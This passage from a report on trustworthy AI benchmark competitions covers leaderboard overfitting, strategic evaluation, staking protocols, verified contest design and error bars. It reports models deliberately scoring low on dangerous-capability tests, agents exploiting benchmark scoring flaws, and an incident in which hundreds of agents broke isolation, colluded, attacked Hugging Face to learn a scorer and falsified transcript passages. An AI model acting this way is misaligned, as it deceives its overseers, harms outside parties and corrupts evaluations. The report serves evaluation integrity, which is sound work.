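for a test with n questions and a team that has submitted k models. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles the logarithm, so the bound rises by only 26%. With ordinary scores, the possible error grows with the square root of k, which is a tenfold increase. The formula leaves out constant factors, so it shows how the error grows but not how large it is.

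The Ladder hides small but real improvements, which makes the leaderboard less useful to honest teams. This may not matter much, since the ranking hardly changed when Blum and Hardt applied a version of it to the submissions from a real Kaggle competition. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) describes a version with added randomness, whose error bound shrinks with test size n as 1/n^0.4 instead of 1/n^(1/3). For 10,000 questions, again without constants, the bound falls from 0.046 to 0.025.

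Fake accounts weaken the protection, since each account gets its own series of announcements. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) reports that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If a contestant has ten accounts, the organiser therefore needs a test ten times as large. Blum and Hardt describe a version that keeps one record per place on the leaderboard instead of one per team. It doesn't assume that each team has a single account, but it announces scores more conservatively.

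A competition with a final date can avoid the problem by ranking everyone on questions it never used for feedback, which Blum and Hardt describe as Kaggle's general practice. The Ladder is more useful for a benchmark that runs continuously.

### Training for the type of question

A developer can also train a model for the kinds of questions a test contains without seeing the actual questions. This breaks no rule and does make the model better at those kinds of questions, but the score becomes a worse guide to its ability on other tasks.

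Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of Chatbot Arena conversations and other data. As the share of Arena conversations rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena objected that an LLM judge marks ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters. The result is still good evidence that training can raise one score without improving a model much on other tasks.

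Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, study the problem as a game between a test organiser and a developer:

1. The organiser publishes its scoring rule and its method for choosing tasks.
2. The developer chooses what to train its model for.
3. The organiser draws the tasks and publishes the score.

The organiser wants good performance on every task that matters to society, weighted by importance, but knows only some of those tasks. The developer wants the highest expected score and may know some of the other tasks from its private tests.

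If the organiser publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that, for any such test, the resulting model is worse than it could have been for some real-world needs. If the organiser instead keeps the list secret and draws one task at random, the developer does best by maximising its average performance over every task it thinks might come up, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is.

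Suppose mathematics, coding and medicine are equally important, and performance in each is the square root of the share of training it receives. The organiser has only mathematics and coding tasks. The table shows the developer's best choice under three beliefs about the test.

| Developer's belief about the test | Share of training for mathematics, coding and medicine | Average performance |
|---|---|---|
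| Mathematics and coding only | 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.47 |
| All three equally likely | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.58 |
| Medicine half as likely as each of the others | 44%, 44%, 11% | 0.56 |

Secrecy helps here even though medicine never appears on the test, because the developer thinks it might. The main result limits how much a mistaken belief can cost:

loss ≤ 4B × TV.

B is the largest difference in performance that any task allows. TV measures how far the developer's belief is from the tasks' true importance, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. In the last row of the table, TV is 0.13 and B is 1, so the bound is 0.53, but the actual loss is only 0.02. Once TV reaches 1/4, the bound gives no information, since the loss can't exceed B anyway. The result is therefore more useful for arguing for secrecy than for predicting its benefit.

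Repeated tests gradually reveal what the organiser cares about. If each round reveals k of the F existing tasks, the bound after t rounds is 4B × kt/(kt + F), assuming the developer starts with an accurate belief. With 400 tasks and eight revealed per round, the bound stops being informative in the 17th round. Random audits of committed questions, such as NoCherry's, would give developers similar hints. Revealing fewer tasks slows the developers' learning but makes the scores noisier, because halving the noise takes about four times as many tasks.

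Truong and colleagues therefore recommend that organisers keep looking for neglected tasks, for example through user complaints, and add them to the test. They simulated 200 rounds using data from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, with an organiser that at first tested only four of eight underlying skills. Without corrections to the test, the gap between the developer's choice and the best one kept growing, whereas with corrections it grew at first and then shrank.

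These developers were simulated, and the theory depends on beliefs that are hard to measure. A real developer might correctly guess that the organiser has no medical questions. Truong and colleagues also acknowledge that secret tests are harder for the public to audit and that new tasks can take a long time to introduce. HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 tasks in five years.

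### A model that doesn't try

Some developers may want a low score, for example on a test of dangerous abilities, where a high score could delay a model's release. The developer could train the model to fail such questions, or the model might fail them without anyone intending it.

A zero-knowledge proof can show that the committed model produced a wrong answer from the agreed prompt, but not whether the model could have produced the right one. If training has taught the model to withhold certain answers, that behavior is part of the committed weights, so the proof is still valid. A commitment likewise fixes the answer but doesn't show whether it was the best the model could give. A low score is therefore much weaker evidence of inability than a high score on fresh, well-made questions is of ability.

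Organisers can catch clumsy attempts to deliberately score low. Someone guessing at random on 100 questions with four options each will get about 25 right, and the chance of getting ten or fewer is about 1 in 7,000. A model that gets only ten right has probably recognised the correct answers to many of the other questions and avoided them. But a model that answers dangerous questions at random looks the same as one that knows nothing about them.

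Better instructions, more attempts or further training may bring out a hidden ability. If they don't, the organiser still can't tell whether the ability is missing or just better hidden.

### Paying people to find errors

When errors are possible to demonstrate but tedious to look for, an organiser could pay people to find them. Shi and Joo (2025), in *Operator*, propose a protocol in which participants stake money on their claims, and they suggest using it for model evaluation. It works as follows:

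1. Someone publishes a task, with rules for checking the result.
2. A solver puts down a deposit, called a bond, does the task and publishes the result with supporting evidence. For a benchmark, this could include a hash of every output.
3. Anyone can challenge the result before a deadline by putting down a bond and pointing to an error.
4. If someone does, the network selects one or more verifiers, who also stake money. They commit to their rulings before revealing them.
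5. If the challenge succeeds, the solver loses its bond and the challenger gets a reward. Either way, others can challenge the ruling too.
6. A result or ruling that nobody challenges in time becomes final.

Shi and Joo argue that honesty pays if

B > F / P,

where B is the solver's bond, F is the cost of making a challenge and P is the estimated probability that the result contains an error. If a challenge costs $50 and the probability is 5%, the bond has to exceed $1,000. Below that, a challenger would lose money on average.

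This condition makes challenges profitable, but it doesn't ensure that honesty is the solver's best choice, because it leaves out what the solver gains by cheating. Shi and Joo also use the same symbol for the probability that a result is wrong and the probability that a solver who submits a wrong result is caught. Suppose a competition offers a prize of $100,000, and a cheat who is caught loses both the prize and the bond. If the chance of being caught is 50%, the bond has to exceed $100,000 to make cheating unprofitable. Even at 90%, it has to exceed about $11,000.

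The protocol can also become less effective when nearly everyone is honest, because nobody then has a reason to check results, and cheating becomes safer. With a bond of $2,000 and a cost of $50, for example, a challenge is worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above 2.5%. Shi and Joo recognise that challengers may neglect obscure tasks, and suggest paying some of them to investigate regardless of profit. An organiser could also plant a few wrong results and reward whoever finds them.

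An error that nobody notices will go unchallenged and become final, just as a correct result would. Shi and Joo assume that at least one participant can detect and demonstrate each error. That's reasonable for a wrong sum or a failed test, but less so for a misjudgment of a summary's quality. Their protocol would also leave the final decision on a disputed summary to verifiers, who may share the solver's mistake.

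Shi and Joo describe the protocol as robust when participants use pseudonyms, but they give no way to tell whether two accounts belong to the same person. A solver who expects to be caught could use a second account to challenge the first and recover some or all of the bond. The organiser could discourage this by destroying part of every lost bond. Someone who controls 40% of the verifier accounts would also have a majority on about 35% of randomly drawn panels of three. Bonds make extra accounts expensive, but a wealthy participant could still afford many. The paper reports no trial of the protocol, so it is unclear how often these problems would occur.

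### Attacks on the scoring system

All the safeguards so far assume that the scoring system rewards the right thing, but it often doesn't. The talk *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* (Kang, 2025) reports that an agent that did nothing outscored o3-mini on TAU-bench, a benchmark for AI agents. Kang also found that 31% of one company's programs that KernelBench had marked as correct were wrong, and that fixing errors in SWE-bench Verified changed 24% of its rankings.

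These faults can reward a model by accident, but a model can also exploit them deliberately. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes an automated audit of ten agent benchmarks. Simple exploits could produce near-perfect results on nine of them, including Terminal-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, usually because of a design flaw that affected nearly every task. The audit doesn't show how often models use such exploits. Al Masoud and colleagues also reviewed 45 studies and found significant vulnerabilities in systems that use LLM judges.

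A proof that the scoring program ran correctly doesn't help if the program itself is flawed. Auditors need to test the scoring system before a competition, including with agents that do nothing and agents that try to cheat.

An incident in July 2026 showed that agents may also look outside the test for ways to cheat. OpenAI was running many agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, when some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked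 rather than to steal the answers.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks because of unintended faults in the benchmark. They also believed that the scorer would check how they had solved a task, though METR understands that it did not. Faulty tasks can therefore distort scores and also give a persistent agent a reason to attack the scoring system. Some agents risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to help the group, so one agent's low score may be a poor measure of its ability.

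METR also found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained falsified passages, all on a small scale. Hashing such a transcript would prove only that nobody changed it after it was hashed. A competition therefore has to record each run somewhere the agent can't reach, and commit to that record instead.

The researchers spent only six days at OpenAI, missed a small part of the agents' activity, and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the transcripts. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report, though METR says none of these were important to its conclusions, except where noted.

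## What would a complete online competition built from these parts look like?

A complete competition would seal its questions, lock the entries, draw the test questions at random, run each model on hardware that signs a statement of what it ran, and publish everything afterwards. This would stop most ways of faking a score. But each round would use up hundreds of new questions, and the result would still depend on trusting the question writers, chip makers and judges. Nobody seems to have run such a competition. The design below is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are assumptions unless a source is named.

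### The contest in eight steps

The contest has 20 models and a bank of 4,000 unseen questions in mathematics and coding. A program can mark 3,200 of them, because the answer is a number, a Lean proof or code that has to pass tests. Marking the other 800 takes judgement, because the answer is something like a prose proof or an explanation of a bug. Each round uses 320 questions that a program can mark and 80 that need judgement.

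1. Commit to the question bank. The organiser hashes each question with its answer key or rubric and a fresh salt, and registers the list with several independent servers, as in NoCherry. At 67 bytes per question, the list takes up about 268 kilobytes. The organiser also publishes the rules on time limits, tools, scoring and failed runs.
2. Commit to the models. Each developer enters one model and publishes a salted hash of its weights, instructions and settings before a deadline.
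3. Draw the questions. A beacon value that appears after the deadline selects 400 questions, the same ones for all 20 models.
4. Answer inside a verified environment. Each model runs in an enclave without internet access. The enclave checks the weights against the developer's hash and keeps the questions hidden from the developer.
5. Commit to the answers. The enclave signs a hash of the answers and posts it to a public log before marking starts.
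6. Score by program where possible. The organiser runs the committed checking programs on the 320 questions they cover.
7. Score the rest by judges. Three LLM judges mark the other 80 without seeing the models' names, and commit to their marks before the organiser reveals who wrote what. To qualify, a judge must first pick out the damaged copy in at least 90 of 100 pairs with planted defects.
8. Publish the record and retire the questions. The organiser releases the 400 questions, keys, salts, answers and marks, including those of failed runs, and never uses the questions again.

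### Cheats and trusted parties

Each step stops a particular cheat but leaves someone to trust.

| Step | Cheat it stops | Party still trusted | If that party fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Commit to questions | The organiser swaps questions after seeing the entries | Question writers | A writer leaks questions, and the hashes still match |
| 2. Commit to models | A developer changes its model after seeing the questions | Whoever checks identities | One developer enters under several names and publicises the best result |
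| 3. Draw questions | The organiser picks questions that suit a favourite | Beacon operators and at least one registration server | The organiser learns the draw early and arranges the bank around it |
| 4. Verified environment | A developer uses another model, a person or the internet | Chip makers and cloud operator | They read the questions or vouch for a model that never ran |
| 5. Commit to answers | Someone changes an answer after seeing the key | Operators of the public log | They delete an entry, and the developer needs its own signed receipt to prove it |
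| 6. Score by program | The organiser marks a rival harshly | Authors of the keys and tests | Correct answers lose points, or faulty ones gain them |
| 7. Score by judges | A judge favours a famous name | The judges and whoever planted the defects | All three judges miss the same kind of error |
| 8. Publish and retire | The organiser hides bad results or reuses known questions | Outside reviewers | Nobody looks, and mistakes stay in the ranking |

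The random draw limits the damage from a leak. Suppose a writer sends a contestant 1% of the bank, with answers. About four of those questions will come up in a round. A model that would have got 70% of them right anyway gains about one correct answer, or 0.3 points. A leak of 10% of the bank would add about 3 points, which could change the ranking without looking suspicious. The organiser should therefore use many writers and let none of them see the whole bank.

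Step 4 is the hardest to carry out. The double-blind trial with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used only one graphics processor, but Trask and colleagues expect the largest models to need clusters of connected enclaves, which they leave to future work. Legal agreements and code review were the main burden in that trial, and the contest would need them for 20 developers.

Some developers will refuse to put their weights in an enclave. Cruz and Aji would let these developers run their models on their own servers, but would label those results as less certain. They also suggest sending a few questions twice to detect a model that changes during the test. Differing answers are weak evidence of a change, since many models don't answer a repeated question the same way.

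Wrong answer keys can change a ranking even if every other step works. Cruz and Aji cite a comparison on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors. On a corrected version, Llama made eight times as many errors as Claude. If reviewers find a faulty question in the published record, the organiser should remove it for every model and recalculate all the scores.

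Adding judges wouldn't necessarily fix step 7. All nine judges in Kohli's study were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. At the same rate, all the judges would be wrong on about four of a model's 80 judged answers, worth up to one point of its total score. Kohli's items were a different kind of task, so the rate here could be higher or lower.

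### How much 400 questions can show

Even an honest score depends partly on which questions come up. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, the typical size of this luck, for n questions marked right or wrong:

√(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the model's accuracy. With p = 0.7 and n = 400, this is 0.023, or 2.3 points.

If two models answer separate sets of 400 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 2.3 × √2, or about 3.2 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, about 6.4 points. A model that scores 73% may therefore be no better than one that scores 68%.

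Asking both models the same questions narrows the margin of error, because neither model gains from an easier set. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, the variance of the difference was about p(1 − p) per question, half the variance that separate question sets would give. The margin of error in this contest would then be about 4.5 points (1.96 × 2.3).

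The table shows what this means for two models that each get 280 of the 400 questions right.

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 238 | 42 |
| Model A wrong | 42 | 78 |

Only the 84 questions that exactly one model gets right affect the gap between the two models' scores. If A got 51 of these right and B got 33, A would lead by 18 questions, or 4.5 points. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 6% of the time.

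Asking each question several times helps too. Wang found that most of the remaining noise usually comes from models giving different answers on different attempts. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error due to the choice of questions was typically less than half that due to varying answers. If the ratio were exactly half in this contest, averaging four answers per question would reduce the margin from 4.5 points to about 2.8. This takes four times the computing but no extra questions.

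These margins apply to two models chosen in advance. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so even if all the models were equally good, about ten pairs would differ by more than the 95% margin. A standard correction for the number of pairs raises the margin for a single answer per question from 4.5 points to about 8.4. If the models were equally good, the top one would also finish about 3 points above the average by luck. The organiser should therefore group models whose scores are too close to separate, instead of ranking them from 1 to 20.

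The formula also assumes the questions are independent. If ten coding questions are about the same program, a single error about the program may cause a model to fail them all. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test, where many questions shared a passage.

### How long 4,000 questions last

At 400 questions a round, the bank lasts ten rounds, so a monthly contest would use it up in ten months and need 4,800 new questions a year.

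More precise results use up the question bank faster. By Miller's sample-size formula, a test needs about 1,830 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points between two models that answer the same questions, so the bank would last only two rounds. With four answers per question and the same assumption about noise as before, a test would need about 730 questions, and the bank would last five rounds.

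Writing questions would probably cost far more than the cryptography. If each question takes ten hours to write and check, at $80 an hour, each round uses up $320,000 of work. Proving 8,000 answers of 4,096 tokens with Sable would cost about $500 at Solberg's estimated price and take one graphics processor about 200 hours, if all the models were open-weight and about the size he tested.

The published questions also serve as an audit of the question bank, so the organiser doesn't have to reveal a separate sample. If 40 of the 4,000 questions are faulty, the first 400 have a 98.5% chance of including at least one. However, any faulty questions found this way will already have affected the first scores.

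An organiser that trusts its enclaves could publish 200 randomly chosen questions each round and return the other 200 to the bank. The bank would then last 19 rounds, but outsiders could check only half of each score. The judges and the organiser's staff would also have seen some of the returned questions.

New questions make it harder to compare rounds. Models from the first and fifth rounds will have answered different questions, so the margin between them is back to 6.4 points, or more if the newer questions are harder. The organiser can retest earlier winners alongside the new entries if their developers agree. Wohnig and colleagues warn that someone who writes questions after a model appears can choose ones that favour or handicap it. The organiser therefore needs to commit to each new batch before entries open, though this doesn't protect models that are already public.

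### Compared with today's tests

The table compares the design with a public leaderboard that uses a fixed set of questions and with a test that a company or institute runs privately.

| | Public leaderboard | Private test | This design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Developers must not train on the questions or hide bad attempts | The organiser must choose, protect and mark the questions properly | Several parties must each do one job, and outsiders can check much of it later |
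| Main cost | Writing the questions once | Writing the questions and keeping them secret | New questions every round, legal agreements and code review |
| Speed | Often within hours | Hours or days after a request | At the end of the next round |

A public leaderboard is best for everyday development, where researchers need to see which questions their model failed and try again. A private test gives quick results on unseen questions, but outsiders can't tell whether a surprising score comes from a better model or a bad question. The eight-step design is too slow and expensive for either purpose. It is better suited to an occasional result that many people will rely on, such as the award of a large prize. Cruz and Aji similarly propose running their sealed exam alongside ordinary benchmarks, perhaps once a year.

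### Competitions that already combine several steps

Several live projects use some of these steps. PeerBench's prototype is one of the closest to a complete competition because it covers the first and last steps, but it has no verified environment.

First Proof tests models on research problems in mathematics. According to The Sociable, eleven mathematicians created the first batch of ten problems and kept the solutions encrypted until 13 February 2026. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that some of the models' answers were nearly impossible to check, and that it was sometimes hard to tell how much the people using the models had helped.

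For the second batch, the organisers ran the tests themselves. Harvard CMSA's *First Proof, Second Batch* (2026) explains that mathematicians marked the solutions without knowing who had produced them, on a four-level scale from "essentially flawless" to rejected. The organisers also planned to publish the referees' reports. This covers blind marking and publication, with human experts instead of LLM judges, but the organisers seem to have used no random draw and no hardware proof of which model ran.

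The best model got six or seven of the ten problems basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. That score estimates its ability on similar problems with a margin of about 30 percentage points either way. Expert marking makes each result more reliable, but it would be hard to extend to 400 questions and 20 models.

Contests on Kaggle handle larger numbers of entries by using answers that a program can check. In the third AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), every answer was a whole number from 0 to 99,999 (Nakago, 2026, *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify*). In an earlier round, according to NVIDIA's *Math Test?*, the company's team submitted models to Kaggle and waited about five hours for a score on 50 problems. At 70% accuracy, a score on 50 problems has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. Nakago also reports that high-variance approaches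 did well in the third contest. A small test can favor such approaches, because an erratic model has a better chance of an exceptional score than a steady one with the same average.

ARC Prize runs a similar contest with game-like puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (ARC Prize, 2026) describes a hidden set of games and a $37,500 prize for the best open-source entries up to 30 June. Outsiders can examine the winning code because it is published, which they couldn't do with only a hash of secret weights. But neither contest seems to publish a commitment to its hidden questions or use a beacon to draw them, so contestants have to trust the organisers and Kaggle.

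None of these competitions seems to combine a beacon draw with a verified environment. The video benchmark that Karamuk and colleagues are planning should at least add the beacon draw.
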